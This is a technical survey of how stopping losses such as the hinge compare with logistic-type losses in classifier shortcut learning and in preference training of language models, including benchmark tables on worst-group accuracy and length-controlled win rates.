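| Marg-log, λ = 0.1 | σ(−m) − 2λm/(1 + m²) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 2.65 |
| σ-stitch, u = 1 | σ(−m) below u, −σ(m − 2u) above | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 → −0.27 | −0.73 | 1 |

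All four reverse, but with very different strength. At these settings, the σ-damped loss pushes back with a weight of at most about 0.05, so in practice it is close to a stopping loss. Spectral decoupling pushes back harder as the margin grows.

### Results on images and comments

Puli and colleagues tested these losses on three standard benchmarks. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that only 1,387 of the 24,267 blond people in CelebA are men. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the shortcut is the background, which is misleading in 240 of the 4,795 training images. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups.

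The measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where the model is least accurate. For the first number in each cell, the researchers chose the model's settings using validation data labelled by group. For the second, they had no group labels and chose settings by average accuracy across classes.

| Loss | CelebA (%) | Waterbirds (%) | CivilComments (%) |
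|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic-type loss | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| σ-damped | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

All four losses beat ordinary training on every dataset, by 5 to 19 points. With group labels for validation, they also beat Just Train Twice, a two-stage method for reducing shortcuts, on both image datasets and came close to it on CivilComments. Each figure averages only two runs, and the CelebA result for ordinary training had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, but the improvement is too consistent across losses and datasets to dismiss.

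The cause is harder to identify because the comparison includes no loss that stops without reversing, such as the hinge loss. It therefore can't separate the benefit of dropping well-classified examples from the benefit of pushing their margins down. Testing a version of each loss that stays flat beyond its minimum would separate the two. The σ-damped loss reverses only mildly, which hints that strong reversal isn't necessary, but its weight also falls much faster than the logistic weight before it reverses.

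Ordinary training can produce some of the same effect. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay moved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. The best ordinary model came from epoch 13 of a run with high values of both, when the loss was about 0.4 both on examples that agreed with the shortcut and on those that didn't. If all margins were equal, a loss of 0.4 would mean a margin of about 0.7. Puli and colleagues suggest that these settings made training too unstable for margins to grow large. A developer who compares a stopping loss with a badly tuned logistic loss could therefore credit the stopping loss with an improvement that better tuning would also have produced.

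### Shortcuts under the squared loss

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that the squared loss, which does not maximise margins, also fails to prevent shortcut learning, so maximising margins cannot be the only cause. The paper uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a mathematical description of how training on one example changes a network's output on others, to explain why networks learn shortcuts early, but its result about the end of training needs only the squared loss and a linear model.

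They assume that the data form clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. Let cluster k contain a share πₖ of the data and have its centre at μₖ, and let V be the average variance of examples around their centres. The expected squared loss is then

Σₖ πₖ(yₖ − w·μₖ)² + V‖w‖².

The second term appears because a larger w amplifies the scatter within each cluster. It acts as a penalty on the length of w, although nobody added one. If the centres are perpendicular, the best weight along the direction of cluster k has the size

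πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (V + πₖ‖μₖ‖²).

Suppose the data form two clusters with centres of length 1, one with 90% of the data and one with 10%. With V = 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, so the small cluster counts almost as much as the large one. With V = 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the model fits the large cluster reasonably well but mostly fails to fit the small one.

Strong spectral decoupling has the same problem. When λ is large, the penalty keeps margins near zero, where the logistic loss is close to ln 2 − m/2. Adding λm² and completing the square gives

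λ(m − 1/(4λ))² + a constant,

which is a squared loss with a small target. So as λ grows, the classifier approaches the one that the squared loss would have produced, with whatever shortcut that one has. Lim and colleagues confirmed this with a small network on four clusters of points: with a strong penalty, the boundary between the classes moved to the squared-loss boundary.

The two papers do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions. In the linear problem of Puli and colleagues, the intended feature has no scatter and there are more examples than features, so only one solution makes all margins equal. With scatter, a linear model can't make them all equal. With more parameters than examples, it can do so in many ways, including by memorising the examples. In Case 4 of the previous section, every training margin was exactly 1 and the model still misranked new shortcut-opposing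 pairs. The benchmark results also suggest that a shortcut can persist but be weaker than it would have been under ordinary training.

The loss is one of several influences on which shortcuts a model learns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages of handwritten digits and more complex photographs. Networks with the standard activation function relied mostly on the simple digits. Replacing the activation function could shift this preference toward either the digits or the photographs.

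### What is known about the hinge loss itself

Nobody seems to have published results for a plain hinge loss on Waterbirds or CelebA. In work on gradient starvation, Tachet des Combes and colleagues worked out how fast a network learns under the hinge loss, but they proved their starvation theorem only for the logistic-type loss. *Gradient Starvation* also focuses on that loss.

The closest thing to a direct test is a theorem in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). It covers a network with one hidden layer, trained with the hinge loss on data with two features, each of which perfectly predicts the class. The simple feature is −1 for one class and 1 for the other. The complex feature is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other, so no single cut-off separates the classes. A classifier with a large margin would use both features equally,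 but the trained network uses only the simple one. Its weights on the complex feature barely move from their random starting values.

The size of the learned weights may explain this. In a network with k hidden units, each unit's weight on the simple feature grows to about 2/√k, and each unit contributes to the output with a factor of 1/√k. About half the units are active on any example, so the output comes to k/2 · 2/√k · 1/√k = 1, the threshold where the hinge loss's gradient vanishes. The simple feature alone brings every example to this threshold, which leaves almost no gradient for learning the complex feature.

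This is the starvation that a stopping loss can cause when no training example opposes the shortcut. In the problem of Puli and colleagues, the maximum-margin solution relies on the shortcut, whereas here it would use both features, and the network stops well short of it. So whether training for longer on well-classified examples helps depends on whether the intended feature or memorised noise increases the smallest margins more easily.

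In further experiments, Shah and colleagues altered the simple feature so that it could predict only 95% of labels, and kept several complex features that predicted all of them. The networks correctly classified 98% to nearly 100% of the training examples but only about 95% of the test examples, and scrambling the complex features did not change their predictions. The networks had apparently memorised many of the exceptions. Training examples that contradict the simple feature therefore do not guarantee that a network will learn the intended one, at least when those examples are rare and repeated many times during training.

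### One pass over noisy preferences

Preference training often lasts a single epoch, so the limit matters less than in these experiments and the path towards it matters more. An optimiser whose distance from its limit shrinks like 1/log t is still far from it after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. The maximum-margin theorem therefore doesn't show that stopping is pointless in preference training, because the logistic and hinge losses may still have produced very different models when training ends.

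The labels are also noisy. If annotators disagree about similar pairs, no weighting of a few general features can fit every label, and the theorem no longer applies. The logistic loss then has a finite minimum, and different losses have different minima, as in Case 3, where annotators favoured length. A large language model could still make its training pairs separable by memorising the noisy ones, but only over repeated passes through the data.

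*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) comes closest to the single-epoch case. Its network trains on each example only once, using the logistic loss. The label depends on whether two inputs have opposite signs, which no linear function can express. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of examples.

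The network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Examples where the shortcut agrees with the true rule then have large margins and little weight, which slows the learning of both features. If exceptions are rare enough, the network fails on nearly all of them, even after seeing as many examples as it would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut. This happens without memorisation, so training for a single pass does not by itself prevent the network from relying on shortcuts.

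A larger share of exceptions changes the outcome. The shortcut's contribution to the margin then stops growing near ln((1 − λ)/λ), the same value that the logistic loss gives a reward model that can detect only which response is longer. The exceptions now counterbalance the agreeing examples, and the true rule can catch up. In simulations with enough exceptions, the network eventually classified both groups correctly, although some of its neurons kept the shortcut. In a simplified model of one neuron, the true rule grows at a rate of

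2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ),

which is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are.

A hinge loss would probably reach a similar balance, because agreeing examples return to training when their margins fall below the threshold, as in Case 1. At that balance the two groups would have equal total weight, as they do under the logistic loss, so stopping would give the exceptions no extra advantage. However, neither the theorem nor the simulations cover the hinge loss, and a small network trained from scratch only loosely resembles a language model that can already recognise both length and quality.

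The length shortcut has exceptions in over a third of the pairs in the datasets of Singhal and colleagues, compared with 5% of the images in Waterbirds, a classifier benchmark. So the classifier results are a better guide to how models learn stylistic habits that nearly always mark the chosen response than to how they learn length.

The argument for equal margins applies less well to preference pairs. A person's hair either is blond or isn't, so it makes sense to give every photograph the same margin. But one response can be slightly or much better than another, and a model that scored only quality would give those pairs different margins. Forcing equal margins can then create a shortcut, as the squared loss did in the variant of Case 1 where short answers won by twice the usual quality gap.

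## Giving more weight to hard examples in classifiers

When a stopping loss drops the separated pairs, the remaining pairs supply a larger share of the gradient. Classifier researchers have shifted weight toward hard examples more directly, by finding the examples a model gets wrong and counting them more heavily. The best-known methods, from 2019 to 2021, often greatly improve accuracy on examples that oppose the shortcut, but the results depend on how a method finds the hard examples and when training ends.

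### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured images of handwritten digits so that the colour almost always matched the digit. A network trained on these images to name the digit was right on only 50% of test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, while a network trained without the correlation was right on 96%. A network trained to name the colour scored nearly 100%, so the correlation did harm only when the misleading feature was the easier one to learn. When the network was trained to name the digit, the loss on images whose colour matched the digit soon fell to nearly zero, while the loss on the other images rose before it began to fall.

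Their method trains two networks side by side and uses the failures of one to weight the examples for the other.

1. The biased network learns with generalized cross-entropy, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by p^q, where p is the probability of the correct label and q is between 0 and 1. Examples that the network already classifies well count for relatively more, so it commits to whatever it learned first.
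2. The second network learns with the ordinary loss −log p, multiplied for each example by W = L_B/(L_B + L_D), where L_B and L_D are the ordinary losses of the biased and the second network on that example.

Suppose an image agrees with the shortcut, and the biased network gives its correct label a probability of 0.99 while the second network gives it 0.8. The weight W is then 0.04. For an image that opposes the shortcut, W is 0.71 if the two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.3.

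When 99.5% of the training digits agreed with the shortcut, the method raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35% to 63%. At 95% agreement, the gain was smaller, from 78% to 85%. The method uses generalized cross-entropy to strengthen a shortcut on purpose, while FocalPO, which is nearly equivalent, is meant to improve preference training.

One weakness is that the biased network may not be biased enough. The 2022 paper *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* reports that even a few examples that oppose the shortcut make it harder for this network to learn the shortcut. Some of those examples then get low weights when the second network is trained, though they should get high ones.

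### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure with no deliberately biased loss.

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a second model, showing it each error-set example several times per epoch and every other example once.

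The first stage has to be short, because a model that fits every training example leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, the method worked best with a first stage of 40 to 60 epochs.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) requires someone to label the shortcut in every training example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the data into groups by label and shortcut, such as water birds on land, and minimise the highest average loss among the groups. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each batch, it increases the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight.

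An example's weight therefore depends on its group's loss rather than its own loss. A single mislabelled image gets little weight, however large its loss, if the model has learned the rest of its group.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is negation words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. CVaR DRO, in the second row, trains at each step only on the fraction of examples with the highest loss.

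| Method | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | MultiNLI (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Only group DRO used group labels in training, but the researchers tuned every method on validation data with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and Learning from Failure to 44.1%. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% when tuned on only 119 validation images with group labels.

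*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) reports that retraining only the last layer on held-out data with balanced groups gives results similar to group DRO. This suggests that ordinary training had already taught the network the intended feature, but the last layer relied on it too little.

### Fixed and moving weights

CVaR DRO is the closest of these methods to a stopping loss, because both give zero weight to examples the model already fits well and update which examples those are throughout training. It improved results by 17 points on CelebA but by three points or less on the other benchmarks.

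Liu and colleagues attributed CVaR's weak results to changes in which examples it selected. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up 19% of Just Train Twice's error set, but its share of the CVaR selection varied between 1% and 10%. To test whether such changes mattered, they recomputed Just Train Twice's error set during the second stage. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 epochs, 86.8% every 30, 72.1% every 20 and 77.1% every 10.

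This result is evidence against stopping losses, but it is not decisive. The CVaR cut-off is relative, so an example that opposes the shortcut can drop out because other examples have become harder. Under a hinge loss, such an example keeps its full weight until its own margin passes the threshold.

Focal loss also bases an example's weight on the current model. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias*, a 2023 paper on debiasing with focal loss, contrasts generalized cross-entropy with focal-style weighting, which favours the examples a classifier finds hard so that the classifier does not ignore them. But plain focal loss has no biased network to compare against, so it cannot distinguish an example that is hard because of the shortcut from one that is hard for any model.

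### Why fixed weights lose their effect

The effect of a fixed weight can disappear if training continues long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to how often a network predicted "dog". Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the effect, because the networks could still fit every label.

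A case with two training examples shows why. Suppose their feature vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and the first example counts w times as much as the second. At large margins, the logistic loss makes the margins grow at rates proportional to w·e^(−m₁) and e^(−m₂). Solving these equations gives, after long training,

m₁ − m₂ ≈ ln w.

For w = 256, the first margin is larger than the second by about 5.5. When the second margin is 5, the first is about twice as large, but when the second is 50, the first is only 11% larger. A linear classifier's decisions depend on the direction of its weights, so a fixed difference eventually stops mattering as the margins grow. The maximum-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues leads to the same conclusion for any separable data, because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and duplicates don't change the maximum-margin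 solution.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the exponential tail of the loss. They replace it with a polynomial tail, so that at large margins the loss behaves like 1/m^α. With α = 1, the two margins in the example grow at rates proportional to w/m₁² and 1/m₂², which gives

m₁/m₂ ≈ w^(1/3).

The weight now sets the ratio between the margins, so its effect persists as they grow. A weight of 256 makes the first margin about 6.3 times the second, because 6.3 is roughly the cube root of 256. The cube root also explains one of their more surprising results. They prove that, for two classes of unequal size, the polynomial loss works well when the rare class has a weight near the cube of the imbalance, while the maximum-margin classifier is wrong at least one time in eight. In experiments with neural networks,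 their reweighted loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9 points.

A loss with a polynomial tail gives well-separated examples more weight than the logistic loss does, which helps preserve the effect of importance weights. A hinge loss can't preserve it this way, because it gives no weight to examples beyond the margin. If some setting of the model gives every example zero hinge loss, that setting is a minimum under any importance weights, although the weights can influence which minimum training reaches.

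Giving more weight to hard examples also keeps its effect when the model is prevented from fitting all the training data. With default settings, the group DRO model of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified every CelebA training image but only 41.1% of test images in the worst group, the same as ordinary training. This gap suggests that the network had memorised the rare group. A much stronger penalty on large network weights raised worst-group test accuracy to 86.7%, and early stopping raised it to 88.3%. With the same changes, ordinary training reached 37.8% and 25.0%, so the improvement came from combining the group weights with a limit on fitting.

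Another solution is to subsample the larger groups, removing some of their examples. Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling changed their networks' predictions even after long training. In their work on memorisation, Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling the majority improved large models' accuracy on minority groups, where upweighting the minority failed. Subsampling can move the maximum-margin solution, and it leaves fewer examples where the shortcut helps.

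A 2025 study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, reproduced the fading effect on synthetic data and small images. When no linear boundary could separate the classes, the lasting effect of the weights depended on whether the model could represent the true rule. Noisy preference data are closer to this inseparable case, provided the model does not memorise the noise.

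### How many hard examples oppose the shortcut

Liu and colleagues checked the error sets against group labels withheld from training. Across the four benchmarks, the error sets contained 67% to 97% of the worst group. That group made up only 2% to 19% of each error set, but this was 2 to 16 times its share of the data.

Groups other than the worst one also oppose the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the group figures imply that birds on the wrong background made up about 45% of the error set, compared with 5% of the training data. Most of the rest were water birds on water, which agree with the shortcut but belong to the rarer class. In CelebA, about three quarters of the error set were blond women, who also agree with the shortcut but belong to a rare class.

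Removing the water birds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so these extra examples were useful. Replacing each example in the set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only to 86%. The method works mainly by changing the balance between groups, so it matters little whether the individual examples are especially hard.

Results on more datasets are less consistent. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested several measures of difficulty. EL2N, the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct label, identified shortcut-opposing examples substantially better than chance on all five datasets in their main comparison. Another measure counts how often a model learns an example and then forgets it. Its average precision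 was well above chance on Waterbirds (24% versus 5%) but only slightly above chance on MetaShift, another image dataset (36% versus 30%).

### Mislabelled examples among the hard ones

A method that gives more weight to misclassified examples also gives more weight to mislabeled ones. This is a bigger problem in preference data than in Waterbirds, which combines photographs of known bird species with new backgrounds.

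A simple calculation shows how large the problem could be. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 70% of pairs, annotators mislabel 20% of pairs at random, and a model ranks responses by length alone. The longer response is then labelled better in 62% of pairs, close to the figure for RLCD, the dialogue dataset used by Singhal and colleagues. The model's ranking differs from the label in the other 38%, made up of 24% where the shorter response really is better and 14% where the label is wrong. Mislabelled pairs are therefore 37% of the error set, almost twice their share of the data.

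The problem is worse when the shortcut has few exceptions. If the longer response were truly better in 95% of pairs, with the same rate of labelling errors, 83% of the error set would be mislabelled. Rare exceptions make a shortcut easy to learn and easy to detect from a model's errors, but they also mean that most of those errors are due to wrong labels.

Experiments confirm that difficulty scores detect wrong labels. On two image datasets, *Data Pruning* (2026) found that removing examples by EL2N score gave about the same accuracy as an oracle that removes mislabelled examples before clean ones. Dharmasiri and colleagues left out the hardest 3% of examples, then selected a small training set from the next hardest. This improved worst-group accuracy in several cases where the original selection had failed badly, even though it left fewer shortcut-opposing examples in the training set.

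Learning from Failure has some protection against wrong labels because it weights each example by comparing the losses of two networks. If a mislabelled example has the same loss in both, W is 0.5 however large that loss is. This is still more than ten times the weight of the shortcut-agreeing image in the earlier example. Hinge and focal losses lack this protection because they depend only on the margin.

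### Removing easy or hard examples

Data pruning is the closest experimental counterpart to a loss that drops examples, although pruning removes them before training starts. Researchers developed it to save computation. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked the training examples in ten datasets by difficulty, using EL2N, and kept the hardest 40%, the easiest 40% or a random 40%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74.6% with the hardest examples, 58.2% with a random set and 30.2% with the easiest. The hardest examples beat the random set on six datasets, tied on one and lost on three. Two of those three, CivilComments and MultiNLI, are the only language datasets in the study. The third was CelebA, where the easiest examples gave 79.0% and the hardest 38.3%.

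Choosing which examples to keep is riskier when fewer are kept. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) kept only 10% in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. On Waterbirds, training on the hardest examples gave 88.1%, better than the 81.2% from training on all the data. On UrbanCars-B, a set of car images with misleading backgrounds, the hardest examples gave 28.5%, worse than the 66.0% from all the data and the 51.1% from a random 10%.

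Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, recommend removing the hardest examples from some datasets instead of giving them more weight. They drew a line through 100 images from one class of a ten-class dataset, or 0.2% of the training images, and added the same line to test images of another class. When the 100 training images were the easiest of their class, the network learned the line early but later stopped using it. When they were the hardest, the network misclassified almost every test image with the line.

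The same pattern appeared in a more natural task, telling men from women in photographs. In the training data, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing the easiest men with glasses first did not help, even when up to 97% of the men with glasses were removed.

The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because the hard examples differ between the two datasets. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is strong but has exceptions, and the hardest examples are often those exceptions. In the glasses data, no training example contradicts the shortcut. The hard examples there include men whose faces contain little information the network can use, so it relies on the glasses instead.

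Fazla and Hashemi try to separate these two kinds of difficulty. They train a biased model that favours low-loss examples, then train a second model to learn what the first one missed. An example with high loss under the first model probably opposes the shortcut, so they keep it. They choose the rest by the second model's loss, either taking examples whose intended feature is easy or sampling across all levels of difficulty when the selection is small. With 10% of the data, this gave 91.9% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on UrbanCars-B.

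The glasses experiment also weakens the second premise of the argument for stopping, that further updates on separated examples would strengthen the shortcut. The easy men with glasses are the examples a stopping loss would drop first, and removing nearly all of them made no difference. The network learned the shortcut from the examples it could not easily classify by face, and a stopping loss would keep training on those until the network had used the glasses to separate them.

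### Conditions for transfer to preference pairs

For these results to carry over, the model must first learn the shortcut strongly enough to misrank the pairs that oppose it. Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition for this in a simplified network. If a share α of examples agree with the shortcut, the shortcut dominates early training when

(strength of shortcut) · (2α − 1) > strength of intended feature.

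In Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so the shortcut has to be only 1.1 times as strong as the intended feature. With the shares that Singhal and colleagues measured, length would have to be 3.8 times as strong as the intended feature on RLCD and 8.8 times as strong on WebGPT. Length may meet this condition in pairs whose lengths differ greatly. Formatting or tone is more likely to meet it in data where one model wrote all the chosen responses, but those data may contain few opposing pairs to give more weight to.

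The hard pairs must also have mostly correct labels, and the model must be able to learn the intended feature from them. Preference data meet these conditions less well than Waterbirds does, since a hard pair may be mislabelled, nearly tied or beyond the model's ability.

Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases and found that the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to stabilise. BERT is normally fine-tuned for three or four epochs. Preference training is similarly short, so a change in weights should still influence the final model.

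A stopping loss can change the relative weights of training examples only if enough pairs that agree with the shortcut cross its threshold before training ends. Few pairs would have done so in the reward models of Singhal and colleagues. Just Train Twice avoids this limit because it multiplies the weight of every misclassified example by a chosen factor, regardless of the other examples' margins.

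Developers need validation pairs in which they know which response the shortcut favours, because the classifier methods lost much of their benefit without such data. A word count is enough to identify the favoured response when the shortcut is length, but someone has to label the pairs for flattery or an overconfident tone.

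## Comparisons of stopping and non-stopping losses in preference training

A direct test of stopping would train the same model on the same preference pairs, once with the logistic loss and once with the hinge loss, and compare the length and quality of the answers. Nobody seems to have published exactly this test. Several studies come close, but most of them also change something besides the shape of the loss, and the best-controlled one does not report answer length for each loss.

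### What else changes with the loss

Two losses at the same β can leave the model at different distances from the reference, and distance alone predicts much of the quality. In their study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They found that the win rates roughly follow a formula from earlier work on RLHF,

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero shows that quality peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and falls after that. If one loss moves the model further than another, the two models can end up on opposite sides of the peak even if both losses teach the same features.

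The learning rate is another confound. Adam cancels a constant difference in gradient size, but hinge and logistic gradients also shrink differently over training, so a learning rate tuned for one loss may work poorly for the other.

The definition of the margin also matters, because it determines which pairs count as separated. Meng and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO gave the chosen response a higher average log probability per token than the rejected one for only about half of the training pairs. A loss that stops on wide DPO margins and one that stops on wide per-token margins would therefore drop different pairs.

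Some methods also add a supervised term that raises the probability of the chosen response on every pair. This term remains active after the hinge term reaches zero, so the model keeps learning from pairs it has already separated, including those with long chosen responses.

Finally, few pairs may reach the hinge threshold in a single epoch when β is small. If the hinge and logistic losses then give similar results, it could be because stopping has little effect or because few pairs reached the threshold.

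### DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries

Rafailov and colleagues avoided most of these problems in their experiments. They applied the logistic, squared and hinge losses to the same DPO margin, with no supervised term, and called the hinge version SLiC. They trained three sizes of Pythia model on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each loss and model size. Every run used the same learning rate and lasted one epoch, or about 720 steps of 128 pairs. The optimiser was RMSProp, which rescales gradients much as Adam does. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

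DPO and SLiC performed similarly, with win rates that rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference. When β allowed the model to move far, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the data. Models trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference at the same β and over-optimised less, and the largest showed little or no decline in win rate. DPO and SLiC also over-optimised in a smaller set of runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogues.

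The similarity of DPO and SLiC is weak evidence that stopping makes little difference to quality. Rafailov and colleagues plot win rates, distance from the reference and ranking accuracy, but not the share of pairs above the hinge threshold. A larger β brings the threshold closer, so the hinge loss probably stopped on more pairs in some runs than in others. If stopping mattered a great deal, DPO and SLiC should have given different results at large β, and the paper reports no such difference. But a large β also keeps both models near the reference, which would hide a difference.

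IPO can differ from DPO even when no pair reaches the hinge threshold, because its squared loss reduces a pair's weight faster as the margin grows. IPO's advantage may also come from keeping the model closer to the reference model. If the model never moves far enough for quality to start falling, it will not show a decline, whatever features it has learned.

These experiments provide little evidence about length. Rafailov and colleagues list length among their evaluations, but they report its relation to the implicit reward only for DPO, in the regression that compared model sizes. IPO's smaller decline also does not imply that it relied less on length. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised when they added a length penalty to DPO. It had better win rates after a correction for length, but in part of the range it did worse than ordinary DPO.

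One of their theoretical examples suggests a limit on how well any loss shape can control answer length. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory pairs, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when the model gives these two responses equal probability. That can be one half each, or almost zero each with nearly all the probability on the third response, which appears in neither pair. The hinge loss constrains the model even less, because its total over the two pairs is the same for every margin between −1 and 1. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to responses outside the data. Answer length depends on where that probability goes, which a loss based only on the margins of training pairs controls only indirectly.

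### Win rates in the SimPO benchmark

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with SLiC-HF, IPO, DPO and several other methods on AlpacaEval 2, and reported both raw and length-controlled win rates. SLiC-HF is the version of SLiC with a supervised term and no reference model. In the "Base" setups, they fine-tuned a model on open chat data and then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the "Instruct" setup below, they started from a finished chat model and trained it on pairs of its own responses, ranked by a reward model. Each cell gives the raw rate, the length-controlled rate and the difference between them in percentage points.

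| Method | Loss | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | Hinge | 8.9 / 10.9 (−2.0) | 24.6 / 24.1 (+0.5) | 13.7 / 12.3 (+1.4) |
| IPO | Squared | 9.4 / 11.8 (−2.4) | 20.3 / 20.3 (0.0) | 14.2 / 14.4 (−0.2) |
| DPO | Logistic | 12.5 / 15.1 (−2.6) | 24.9 / 26.8 (−1.9) | 15.5 / 18.2 (−2.7) |

In all three setups, SLiC-HF had the highest raw rate relative to its controlled rate, followed by IPO and then DPO. This suggests that SLiC-HF, the hinge-based method, produced the longest answers, which is the opposite of what the argument for stopping predicts. DPO also had the best controlled rate in each setup.

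Small differences between the raw and controlled rates are not reliable signs of length, though. Meng and colleagues trained two models from the Llama-3-8B chat model, and their average answer lengths are less than 1% apart, at 1,837 characters for DPO and 1,825 for SimPO. Yet the raw rate is 2.4 points below the controlled rate for DPO and 4.2 points below it for SimPO, a difference of 1.8 points. The spread of 0.6 points for Mistral Base is therefore too small to suggest a difference in length, and only the 4.1 points between SLiC-HF and DPO on Llama-3 are large enough to suggest one.

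Even that difference probably has more to do with how SLiC-HF defines its margin than with stopping. The method uses the total log probability of each response, which tends to be lower for long responses because they contain more tokens. Suppose a 150-token response and a 200-token response both average −1 per token, for totals of −150 and −200. If the longer one is chosen, the pair starts with a margin of −50 and full weight. If the shorter one is chosen, the margin starts at 50, far above the threshold, and the hinge gives the pair no weight. SLiC-HF therefore tends to ignore pairs that oppose the length shortcut from the start of training. Meng and colleagues explain that raising the total for a longer chosen response forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences.

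A fairer comparison for SLiC-HF is contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which has the same kind of margin and the same supervised term but uses the logistic loss. With β = 0.1, the two pairs in the example would start with weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so CPO also begins by favouring pairs with longer chosen responses. CPO had a raw rate of 8.9% and a controlled rate of 9.8% in the Mistral Base setup, and 28.8% and 23.8% in the Instruct setup. The raw rate minus the controlled rate is 1.1 points higher for CPO than for SLiC-HF in the first setup and 4.5 points higher in the second, and CPO's controlled rate is slightly lower in both. The hinge loss therefore looks a little better than the logistic one, but only two setups were compared. Meng and colleagues also stress that every method they tried needed careful tuning, so the methods did not necessarily share a learning rate or a distance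 from the reference.

Another method in the benchmark, RRHF, comes closer to pure stopping. It applies a hinge to the average log probability per token, with the threshold at zero, so the ranking part of the loss stops as soon as the pair is in the right order. Its controlled win rates were 11.6% and 25.3% in the two Mistral setups, compared with 21.5% and 32.1% for SimPO, which uses the same per-token average but keeps rewarding a larger margin after the order is right. RRHF's raw win rates were lower than its controlled rates, which may mean its answers were shorter. Even so, 7 to 10 points of controlled win rate is a large loss, although the supervised term in RRHF could be responsible for part of it.

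### Tests of reward-model losses

Reward models offer a simpler comparison, since they need no reference model and produce no text. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared focal, hinge and squared-margin losses with the ordinary logistic loss, and the logistic loss consistently did best. This result conflicts with the choice of a focal ranking loss for InternLM2. One of the Skywork-Reward models ranked first at the time on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

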